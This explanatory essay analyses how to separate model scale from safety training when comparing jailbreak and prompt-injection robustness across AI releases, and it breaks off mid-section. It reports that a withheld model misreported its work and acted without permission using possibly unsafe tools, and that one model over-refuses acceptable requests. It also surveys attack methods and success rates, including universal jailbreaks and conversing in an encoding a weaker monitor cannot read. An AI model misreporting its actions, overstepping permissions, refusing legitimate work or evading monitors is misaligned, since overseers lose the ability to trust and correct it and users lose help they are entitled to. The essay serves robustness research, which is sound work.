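# Separating model scale from safety training when comparing the robustness of newer and older AI models

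## Why a newer model cannot simply be compared with an older one

An AI model is robust to the extent that it follows its developer's safety rules when someone tries to make it break them. Developers of large language models often publish a measure of robustness with a new release, and the new model is usually more robust than the old one. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests where attackers try to get forbidden help with hacking, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

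It is hard to tell what improved between those two models because OpenAI both built a more capable model and trained it in new ways to resist attack, and outsiders have no version of Astra with only one of these changes. Statisticians call this problem confounding. A confounder is a factor that varies with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome, so a simple comparison attributes the confounder's effect to the supposed cause. Here the supposed cause is the model's growth in size or ability, and the confounder is everything its developer did in the meantime to defend it.

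### Models, defenses and attacks

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets them so that the network predicts text well. Scale means either the number of parameters or the computing power used in training. It varies widely even within a model family, the set of models a developer releases under one name. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, for example, ranges from half a billion to 72 billion parameters.

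Capability is how well a model performs general tasks. Researchers usually measure it by benchmark scores, such as the share of graduate-level science questions answered correctly. Capability rises with scale, but better data and methods also raise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, notes that earlier gains came largely from bigger models with more data and computing power, but that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation at the time of use. A new model can therefore be more capable than an old one without being larger, so "scale" and "capability" are not interchangeable when the models come from different years.

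Developers first pre-train a model, which takes weeks or months and most of the computing power. They feed the network billions or trillions of examples to produce a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how that model behaves. For instance, people rate its answers, and further training rewards the kind they rate well. Most safety training, which is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation, happens at this stage. One variety, adversarial training, trains the model on examples of successful attacks against it. Because this method needs particular failures to train on, developers and attackers end up in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a "cat and mouse" game, in which developers update the model after each new attack and attackers respond with another.

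Safety training is only one part of safety effort, which covers everything a developer invests in robustness. Developers also remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training and add filters outside the model that screen what users send and what the model returns. The division of work between model and filters can change from one release to the next. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI concentrated on protections outside the model, with additions including classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. For Astra, it invested further in the model's own refusals. Testing the model alone would capture the work on refusals but not the effect of the classifiers.

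Attacks come in two main kinds. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone uses hostile instructions to make an AI agent act against its user, who is often the victim, or against its deployment rules. An agent is a model that can browse, write files or send messages, and the hostile instructions are often in material it reads, such as a web page.

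The usual measure of robustness for both models is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behavior. A lower rate means a more robust model. Two choices in how the rate is defined can change it substantially.

A comparison of robustness depends partly on which requests are counted. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, counted only the requests that a model had refused before the attack began. Otherwise, a failure under attack could mean either that the attack worked or that the model would have failed without it. In their test of Qwen2.5 chat models, the half-billion-parameter version refused about 56% of harmful questions with no attack, and the 14-billion-parameter version refused about 98%. Counting every question would treat the small model's unprovoked answers as successful attacks, and would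 show a benefit of scale that was unrelated to resisting attacks.

Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, prompt injections still succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries. If the tries were independent, which real ones are not, the same attack on the same model would succeed about 7% of the time on a single try. Reported rates for more recent models are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives success rates after 15 tries, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, of 5.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. But the 2% rate after 15 tries and the 50% rate after ten come from different tests, so the gap between them is not a measured improvement.

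### Two explanations for one improvement

If the measurement is sound and the newer model is harder to attack, one explanation is that it is more capable. Many attacks disguise a request, and a model that better understands language and context will recognize more disguises. On this view, robustness improves along with the model's other abilities, and would have improved even if the developer had repeated the older model's safety training unchanged.

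There is some evidence that greater capacity itself makes models more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compared how much hostile disturbance 21 language models could tolerate while learning a task from examples in the prompt. Models that scored below 70% accuracy with no disturbance tolerated almost none. Among the rest, tolerance generally rose with capacity, although in one comparison a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outdid a 7-billion-parameter one. Instruction tuning, which is training to follow instructions, helped small models pass the 70% threshold but did not account for the trend. The larger doubt is whether the result applies to jailbreaks, because these models had to label text correctly, and a model that can label a request as unsafe may still answer it.

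The rival explanation is that the developer invested more in making the newer model robust. It trained the model against more attacks, paid more people to look for weaknesses, patched what they found and added better filters. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains its newest model's robustness this way, crediting "new robustness safety training techniques" and a program of jailbreak testing and repair. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, also treats effort as the main factor. Some improvements do look like the result of training. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more requests that it ought to accept. That looks more like a greater tendency to refuse than a better ability to recognize attacks, though it could be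 some of both.

Greater capability may not improve robustness at all, because a more capable model offers attackers openings that a weaker one does not. The UK AI Security Institute describes an attacker who converses with a strong model in a language or encoding that the weaker program monitoring the conversation cannot read. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge"), suggests that highly capable models may reason their way around the limits set by their training. It offers this as one of several possible reasons why two large and fairly recent models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, still had attack success rates as high as 63%. Capable models are also given more tasks. An agent that reads email and browses the web encounters hostile text in places that a plain chatbot never sees, and its safety training may not have covered them. So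 with effort held constant, greater capability could improve robustness, reduce it or have almost no effect, and finding out which requires evidence.

If newer models are more robust because they are more capable, robustness will keep improving as models do, and developers who are behind will catch up as soon as they can train a comparable model. If the robustness comes from developers' safety efforts instead, it will last only as long as that work continues, and a developer who matches the leaders' capability on a small safety budget will release a powerful model that is easy to misuse.

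### How the release date misleads

Newer models are more capable than older ones because developers have more computing power and better methods. They also receive more safety effort, because developers know more attacks and have more reason to worry about them. Capability and safety effort may each affect robustness. Capability and robustness rise together from older models to newer ones, but they would do so even if capability had no effect on robustness, because the increase in safety effort would raise robustness on its own.

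Greater capability can also lead developers to put more effort into safety. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The effect of capability on robustness can therefore mean either the total effect, which includes whatever developers do in response to a more capable model, or the direct effect, with safety effort held constant. The total effect may be enough for a policymaker who wants to know how robust next year's models from the same careful companies will be. Predicting the robustness of models from a developer that responds differently requires the direct effect, which a trend line through successive releases does not provide.

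A little algebra shows how far off such a line can be. Suppose attack success depends on capability and effort in the simplest possible way:

R = a + bC + gS + error

R is the attack success rate, C the model's capability and S the safety effort behind it. The coefficient b is the quantity in dispute: the number of percentage points by which attack success changes when capability goes up one step and effort stays put. The coefficient g is the same thing for effort, and it is negative if the effort does any good. The constant a sets the starting level. The error term collects everything else, on the assumption that the rest is unrelated to C and S. (This simple form also leaves out interaction, the case where the effect of capability depends on how much safety training a model has had.)

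Now take an analyst who cannot observe S, plots R against C, and fits the best straight line. The slope of that line is the covariance of C and R divided by the variance of C. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, and covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Put the equation for R into that fraction. The constant a drops out, because it never changes. The term bC contributes b·var(C), the term gS contributes g·cov(C,S), and the error contributes nothing on average. Division by var(C) leaves

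slope = b + g · cov(C,S) / var(C)

The analyst wanted to estimate b but got b plus an extra term. The fraction in that term is the average number of steps by which safety effort rises for each step of capability. The extra term disappears only if safety effort has no influence on attacks (g = 0) or if effort and capability are uncorrelated (cov(C,S) = 0). Neither is likely for successive models from one company. When g is negative and the covariance is positive, the extra term is negative, and capability looks more protective than it is.

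An invented example shows the size of the error. A developer releases four generations of a model, with capability 1, 2, 3 and 4 and safety effort 1, 2, 4 and 5 on some agreed scale. In the first version, only effort matters, and attack success is 70 − 10S, where S is safety effort. In the second, each step in capability also adds 3 points of attack success.

| Generation | Capability (C) | Safety effort (S) | Attack success, effort alone matters: 70 − 10S | Attack success, capability also does harm: 70 + 3C − 10S |
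|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 63% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 30% | 39% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 32% |
| True effect of one capability step | | | 0 points | +3 points |
| Slope of the fitted line | | | −14 points | −11 points |

In the version where capability has no effect, each step of capability still appears to cut attack success by 14 points. Average capability is 2.5 and average effort is 3. Multiplying each generation's distance from average capability by its distance from average effort, then adding the products, gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 7. The squared distances for capability add up to 5, so effort rises by 7/5 = 1.4 steps per step of capability. Each step of effort lowers attack success by 10 points, so the slope for capability is 0 + (−10) × 1.4 = −14.

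The analyst could not see the error from the plot. The line accounts for 98% of the variation in attack success, which most people would take as a sign of a solid finding. More data would not help, because four hundred releases following the same pattern would still give −14. The margin of error would be much narrower, so the analyst would become more confident in the wrong number.

When each step in capability raises attack success by 3 percentage points, the fitted slope is 3 − 14 = −11, which has the wrong sign. Capability makes the model easier to attack, but the developer's growing safety effort more than offsets this, so the chart shows a steady improvement that a reader could wrongly attribute to capability. Suppose the developer had instead trained four sizes of one model with the same safety effort, say 4. Attack success would then be 33%, 36%, 39% and 42%, and the fitted slope would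 be the correct +3, because cov(C,S) is zero when S is fixed and the extra term disappears.

Recording safety effort, S, would help less than one might hope, because capability and effort have a correlation of 0.99 across the four invented generations. Once effort is accounted for, only 2% of the variation in capability remains for estimating capability's effect. A regression using perfect figures for both would give the right answer on average, but the margin of error on the effect of capability would be about seven times as wide as if the two had varied independently. When companies raise capability and safety effort together, the separate effects are very hard to estimate from the resulting data.

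The bias can also make capability look harmful. Across developers, the covariance between capability and safety effort can have either sign, since some companies build strong models and spend little on defending them. If the effort figures in the example are reversed to 5, 4, 2, 1, the slope is +14 even though capability still has no effect. Two analysts who sample different sets of models could therefore reach opposite conclusions about capability without either making an arithmetic error.

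### Why safety effort is hard to observe

Safety effort has no natural unit because it combines data filtering, training runs, hours of testing, patches and filters, and a developer can increase one while cutting another. A rough index would still be useful, but outsiders mostly lack the information to build one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. It also acknowledges that some of the wider secrecy about how they build their models protects legitimate trade secrets.

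*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may have come from stricter indicators and the inclusion of companies that had not been scored before. Companies were among their most opaque on training data and training computing power. Several indicators bear directly on S: whether a developer discloses the safety measures it added in post-training, whether it tests and publishes their effect, and whether it releases the code and prompts needed to repeat the test. But even a company that met all of these would have disclosed only what kind of safety training it did and with what result, not how much. Similarly, OpenAI's phrase about new techniques gives a cause but no quantity that could go into a regression.

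Companies often keep model size secret as well. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, lists six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a score of zero for basic model information, a category that includes size. Outsiders can measure the capability of these companies' models with benchmarks, but cannot tell how much of it came from scale. They are left with the release date and the company's name, which are poor proxies for safety effort. The date is the worse of the two because it tracks capability as closely as it tracks safety effort.

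Researchers have therefore looked for comparisons in which not knowing the amount of safety training matters less. Some developers release one model in several sizes, with much the same data and training methods, so scale changes while safety effort stays roughly constant. Some researchers train models of different sizes themselves, with different amounts of safety training, so they know both quantities. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines repeated training runs of a single recipe, which give an idea of how much two models can differ by chance alone. Researchers also try to distinguish models that resist an attack from those too weak to understand it or to carry out the harmful task. Where experiments are impossible, they use statistical controls to compare many models from many developers, relying on whatever public information can stand in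 for safety effort.

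## What comparisons of successive releases show

Before any correction for safety effort, newer models tend to be harder to attack than older ones. But the trend has several exceptions, and models released within a few months of each other can differ as much as successive generations do.

### Evidence of improvement

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests companies' safeguards by attacking them, reported the largest improvement on record. Its testers look for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many harmful requests and draws out answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert time on one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

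In the shorter test, the experts used an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes mainly shows that the company had not blocked a known attack. In the longer test, they had to invent a new one. The Institute names neither system and does not say whether the same company made both, so part of the difference in times may reflect differences between companies. The comparison covers only one pair of systems, in one of the domains that companies defend most heavily, and the Institute cautions that progress can look rapid or slight depending on the systems and kinds of misuse measured. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this testing, calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks have grown more sophisticated as defenses have improved. If so, the later system faced stronger attackers, and the real improvement may be larger than the times suggest.

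*SoK* covers more models, with less effort on each. It tested 13 published attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public benchmark from early 2024. It then retested nine of the models on new goals that overlap very little with HarmBench.

| Model | Year | Group in *SoK* | Attack success, HarmBench goals | Attack success, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | older | 59% | 46% |
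| Mistral-7B | 2023 | older | 62% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2024 | older | 42% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2024 | older | 57% | 52% |
| o1-mini | 2024 | newer | 17% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | newer | 62% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 2025 | newer | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2025 | newer | 24% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | newer | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | newer | 62% | 61% |
| Average, older models | | | 55% | 48% |
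| Average, newer models tested on both | | | 40% | 43% |

The most robust models on HarmBench are all in the newer group. *SoK* singles out o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its text gives about 17% for both, although its figures for Claude average 23%. It calls the change a "qualitative leap" and credits layered defenses, large-scale testing by outside attackers, and training that makes models reason about safety rules before answering.

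The division into older and newer is loose. o1-mini counts as new and Qwen2.5-7B as old, though both date from 2024. The groups also differ in size. Three of the four older models have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the two newer models of known size, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, have hundreds of billions. Those two did no better than the small older models. Alibaba's results even worsened, from 35% for Qwen2.5-Max to 62% for the later Qwen3-235B. However, Alibaba offers Qwen2.5-Max only through its own service, where filters outside the model may have helped.

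A newer model could also do well on HarmBench because its developer had trained it on the benchmark's requests. To check this, *SoK* compares results on HarmBench with results on the new goals. It reports that the newer models' advantage shrank only from 40 percentage points to 36, and concludes that exposure to the benchmark is not the main cause. But those figures compare Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B with o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two most robust of the newer models. Across all nine models, the advantage falls from 15 points to 6. The older models resisted the new goals better than the HarmBench ones, and the newer models did slightly worse, as one would expect if some of the newer ones had learned the benchmark. Qwen2.5-Max is the most suspicious case, because two attacks with a 0% success rate against it on HarmBench succeeded on 74% and 66% of the new goals.

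As a second check, *SoK* trained Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench itself to see whether exposure to the benchmark could make an old model appear as robust as a new one. Average attack success on the benchmark fell from 60% to 32%, compared with 20% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SoK* emphasizes the remaining gap, but the reduction matters more for the question of scale, because the extra training removed about 70% of the difference between these old and new models without changing the old models' size. Attack success on the new goals also fell, by 26 points, so the models had not simply memorized the requests.

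These last figures probably contain a mistake. The retrained Mistral's results on HarmBench are identical, for all 13 attacks, to the retrained Qwen's results on the new goals, which looks like a copying error. With both sets excluded, the retrained Qwen still improved by 20 points on HarmBench and the retrained Mistral by 18 points on the new goals. Attack success also does not measure how models respond to harmless requests, so some of the improvement may have come from models refusing too many of them.

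### Breaks in the trend

Comparing models from one company avoids some of these problems. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models that anyone can download. Mitra ran them all on the same hardware with no filters around them, so the results reflect the models alone. An automated search evolved attacks against each model separately, and a smaller language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

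| Generation | Parameters | Attack success after search | Attack success, plain requests | Cybercrime, after search | Misinformation, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% | 5.2% | 70% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% | 5.2% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% | 11.3% | 83% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% | 4.6% | 2% | 53% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Mitra ran the search three times on each model with different random seeds, and all three results for Gemma 3 (33% to 35%) were higher than any for Gemma 2 (10% to 31%) or Gemma 4 (8% to 15%). Three runs per model are too few for a conclusive test. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result in one group is higher than every result in the other, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance 10% of the time.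 The paper's first version gave probabilities of around 3% because of a software error, and the November 2026 revision withdraws them.

Mitra sent each model 400 plain requests, which involved no search, and about 45 succeeded against Gemma 3 compared with about 21 against Gemma 2. A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance from the choice of requests. It is less certain that the successes were judged correctly, because a larger model that reviewed a sample of the verdicts agreed with only 34 of the 46 in which the smaller judge had called an answer harmful. But the two judges nearly always agreed on whether a model had refused, and counting refusals alone puts the four generations in the same order.

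The three seeds were used for the attack search, so they show how consistently the search performs against one copy of Gemma 3, not whether Google would get an equally vulnerable model if it trained Gemma 3 again.

Each generation was larger than the last, but robustness fell and then recovered, so larger models were not reliably more robust. Mitra suspects that robustness fell because Gemma 3 added image understanding, which may have disrupted earlier safety training. Gemma 4 can also process images and is the most robust of the four, so adding image understanding cannot be enough on its own to lower robustness. Mitra's other possible causes are a different mix of training data, a changed method of safety training, and greater capability, which gives an attacker more harmful material to find. There is no way to choose among these explanations without Google's training details. However, Gemma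 4 almost never failed on cybercrime but still failed on about half of the misinformation attacks. A general improvement in understanding should have helped with both, so the difference looks more like the result of safety training aimed at particular topics.

Attacks that worked on one generation seldom worked on another. When Mitra replayed them on other generations, between 1.4% and 7.9% drew a harmful answer. Each generation lacked most of the old vulnerabilities but had others of its own. A tester who tried only the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 against Gemma 3 would have seen about 5% succeed and might have reported an improvement.

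In a more recent reversal, the newest of three Anthropic models was the least robust. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used an AI attacker to make 7,826 harmful requests of Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges called the answer harmful. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. Most of the reversal came from attacks that make one persuasive attempt and get no feedback, which succeeded 0.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1. The success rate of attacks that search through many prompts rose less, from 5.0% to 8.8%.

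Franco also tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, with a newer model writing the attacks, and a better attacker makes any target look weaker. Franco argues that a better attacker would have raised success about equally for both kinds of attack, which did not happen. The assumption of an equal rise is doubtful. A better writer could easily help persuasion most, because a persuasion attack gets only one attempt, while a search attack can make up for poor attempts with more of them. Franco's other argument is stronger. Search attacks on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, and a better attacker would not cause that drop. Testing Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much the change of attacker matters, but Franco has not done so.

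The evidence for the earlier improvement, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, is stronger because both models faced the same attacker and Fable 5 performed best however strictly the judges scored. However, Fable 5 also returned no answer far more often. The models failed on different topics. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% of the time or less against the two Fable models, while Fable 5.1 was weakest on criminal and economic requests.

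Other developers' models changed less from one generation to the next. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 363 attack scenarios that an earlier study had tried on their predecessors, and asked people to rate how harmful the answers were. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image.

| Older model | Newer model | Older, English | Newer, English | Newer, English and Spanish combined |
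|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 38.6% | 31.2% | 33.4% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62.4% | 50.5% | 41.2% |

Ford and colleagues report that attack success fell in three of the four families, but they compare the older models' results in English with the newer models' results in English and Spanish combined. In English alone, the improvement for OpenAI's models shrinks from 4.5 points to about one. That small change combines a large fall in the success rate of text attacks, from 30% against GPT-4o to 18% against GPT-5, with a large rise for attacks with an image, from 8% to 19%.

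In English, the four developers ranked in the same order of robustness in both generations, which would happen by chance only once in 24 times. The gap between the most and least robust developer was 52 points in the older generation and 39 in the newer, while no family improved by more than 12. A model's developer was therefore a better predictor of its robustness than its generation. Lasting differences in either safety effort or capability could explain this. The order changed in Spanish, where Qwen Omni was easier to attack than Pixtral Large. Because the scenarios date from the earlier study, they may also make the newer models look more robust than they are, as Gemma 2's attacks would have done for Gemma 3.

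### Comparisons at nearly the same capability

All of these comparisons change capability and safety effort together. In the simple model R = a + bC + gS, the change in attack success from one release to the next is

ΔR = bΔC + gΔS

where Δ means the change between the two releases, ignoring chance. One observed difference cannot give both b, the effect of capability, and g, the effect of safety effort. But if capability stays the same, ΔC is zero and only the effect of safety effort remains.

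A single model can provide such a comparison. Davies describes one that his team took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other kinds of harm. Because the model was the same in both tests, neither scale nor general capability can account for the 30-fold difference. Davies attributes it to companies' investment in protecting a narrow set of requests. The Institute largely agrees but adds that misuse is easier to block without hindering honest users when it overlaps little with legitimate work, which may partly explain why biology is better defended. Coverage is uneven even within a single category of misuse, and the Institute's testers found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

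Models from different companies also differ widely in robustness at a given time. Davies puts the time to jailbreak the latest models he discusses at about 30 minutes for some and five hours for others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured such differences more systematically in *AI Security Leaderboard*, for the safety research organization FAR.AI. In June and July 2026 they tested flagship models from four companies with 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 assembled by an expert. They called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

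| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, and none were against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a zero can still fail, since Franco obtained hundreds of harmful answers from Fable 5. Franco counted single answers on a much wider range of topics, and also used attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues left out. Still, all four models were their makers' flagships in the same month, and it is hard to believe that they differed nearly as much in capability as in these results. They were not exactly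 matched, however, so capability could still have contributed if the two models with zeros were also the most capable.

Timm and colleagues also tested some earlier releases. They found no universal jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the test was too easy to show any change between generations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, about as many combinations were universal against the newer model as against the older one, or more. As with Gemma 4, a gain confined to one topic suggests targeted work.

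These contrasts show that robustness can vary enormously among models of about the same capability, and safety effort is the most likely reason. Davies goes further and says that investment, more than smarter models, has driven the improvement over time, citing a competition in which capability and robustness were only weakly related (R² = 0.097). The contrasts cannot establish that by themselves because they hold capability fixed, so they cannot be used to estimate b, the effect of capability on robustness.

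The contrasts also don't show which part of the safety effort caused the difference. An attacker using a company's hosted service cannot tell whether the model's training or a filter around it blocked a request. This matters most for biology, where companies often add a monitoring program built for that category. The five hours that Davies reports could reflect the monitor more than the model, and the 10 minutes could be roughly what the model's training achieves alone. Attackers can switch off a downloadable model's filters and easily remove its trained refusals. The Institute broke such models about as quickly as it broke poorly defended hosted ones.

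### Models that companies do not release

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that companies decided to release, which can introduce selection bias. If a company holds back a model because it does badly on safety tests, its released models look better than its models as a whole.

OpenAI held back a model in this way in September 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes GPT-6.1 Astra as better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes with outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI, which had planned to release the model in October,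 confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Neither fault concerns resistance to attackers, and GPT-6.1 Astra may have been at least as hard to jailbreak as its predecessor. The case does show that a leading company will withhold a more capable model because it is less safe than the one before. If companies treat poor robustness the same way, some declines in robustness will never appear in a chart of successive releases.

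This can hide a trend, as the invented example from earlier shows. With safety effort held constant, the four models had attack success of 33%, 36%, 39% and 42%. If the developer will not release any model above 40%, it holds back the fourth, adds one more step of safety effort that lowers attack success by 10 points, and releases the result at 32%. Outsiders see 33%, 36%, 39% and 32%. The best-fit line through these points is exactly flat, so capability appears to have no effect.

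If the developer had dropped the fourth model instead of repairing it, the remaining three would still give the correct slope, but only because the example leaves out chance. Real results vary from one model to the next for reasons nobody controls. If capability makes models easier to attack, a highly capable model needs more luck than a weaker one to meet the release threshold. The capable models that reach the public will therefore tend to be the lucky ones, and capability will again look less harmful to robustness than it is.

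Release standards also distort comparisons between companies. A second developer with the same four models but no such limit would release the last one at 42%. To an outsider, capability would then appear to harm robustness at only one of the companies, although its effect is the same at both.

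## Model families that come in several sizes

Researchers can hold safety effort roughly constant by comparing models of different sizes from the same release. They attack each model in the same way and measure how the attack success rate changes with size.

This design needs only the models from the developer, but it assumes that models in one family have consistent safety training. Few studies state this assumption. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does, on the grounds that the same team released the models during the same period.

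Even a small difference in safety effort between sizes can reverse the apparent effect of scale. In the invented example, equal safety effort for four sizes of one model gave the correct slope of +3 points. Suppose the developer gives the two largest models one more step of effort because it thinks they could do more harm. Their attack success falls from 39% and 42% to 29% and 32%, and the slope becomes −1. Larger models then look slightly safer, although greater capability still makes models easier to attack.

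### An early finding of no effect

The best-known result from this design is *HarmBench*'s finding of no correlation between size and robustness within model families (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced the benchmark of harmful requests that *SoK* later used, and tested 33 models and defenses. For the size comparison, it used four attack methods on six families, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Robustness differed greatly between families, and the paper concluded that training data and methods were "far more important than model size".

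In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, one strong automated attack succeeded 31.8% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 30.2% of the time against the 13-billion-parameter one. But it succeeded only 5.9% of the time against a different 7-billion-parameter model that they had adversarially trained.

To avoid confusing robustness with competence, they also counted an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did it badly. The exception was copyright requests, where the model had to reproduce the protected text. On those requests, attacks succeeded more often against the largest models, probably because the smaller ones could not recite the text.

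The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because each family offered only a few sizes, so a moderate trend would have been easy to miss. An average over several attacks can also stay flat while some attacks become more effective with size and others less, as later studies found.

### Where larger siblings are easier to attack

In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 59 small models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, and two larger models for comparison. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, one of which was asking the question directly.

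Model size had almost no relationship with average attack success. The rank correlation was +0.11, where +1 would mean that the larger of any two models was always easier to attack, and a correlation that small could easily arise by chance. But for AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, two attacks that put the request inside an elaborate written prompt, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, which would rarely arise by chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models understand such prompts better and so are more likely to comply, whereas very small models often fail to follow them.

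These correlations pool models from many developers, so they do not compare different sizes within one family. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) has the same limitation. It tested 34 popular models as the basis for AI agents and found no correlation between size and security, but developers train their models differently, which could hide a trend within each family. Wang and colleagues' individual results do allow a comparison within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3.

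| Qwen3 model | Plain requests | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | Average of all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36% | 49% | 41% | 45% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| 4 billion | 23% | 49% | 70% | 41% |
| 14 billion | 20% | 10% | 96% | 41% |

With only 70 questions, each rate for a single method has a margin of error of up to 12 points. Even so, SimpleAdaptive clearly became more effective as the models grew, while plain requests became less effective. The average hardly changed. AutoDAN almost stopped working on the largest model, contrary to its pooled correlation of +0.44. In Llama 3.2, SimpleAdaptive's success rate also rose, from 47% on the 1-billion-parameter version to 89% on the 3-billion-parameter version, while AutoDAN's fell from 30% to 10%. AutoDAN's pooled correlation therefore does not reliably predict what happens when one developer makes a model larger.

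Two papers that introduced new attacks found that the larger models in a family were usually more vulnerable. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) compared two sizes in each of four families (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3), and its attack worked better on the larger model in every family. The success rate was higher by an average of 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the set of requests. That average also includes a comparison between generations, because it treats GPT-4o as a larger version of an older model, apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo.

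Meng and colleagues examined five model families and found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models in all of them except Llama 3. They argue that jailbreaks exploit a model's usefulness to undermine its safety, so attacks become more effective if usefulness grows while safety training stays the same.

Attack papers are a skewed sample, however. Researchers want attacks that defeat strong models, so they tend to design and publish ones that exploit the abilities strong models have. These papers are good evidence that some attacks work better on the larger models in a family, but not that most attacks do.

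### Where larger siblings are harder to attack

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found a steep trend in the other direction. Pal sent 400 plain harmful requests to each of 12 models, including three sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Llama, then repeated the requests inside published jailbreak prompts. Because the judging program may have mistaken confused replies for harmful ones, the fourth column applies a harsh check by subtracting every reply that was neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer.

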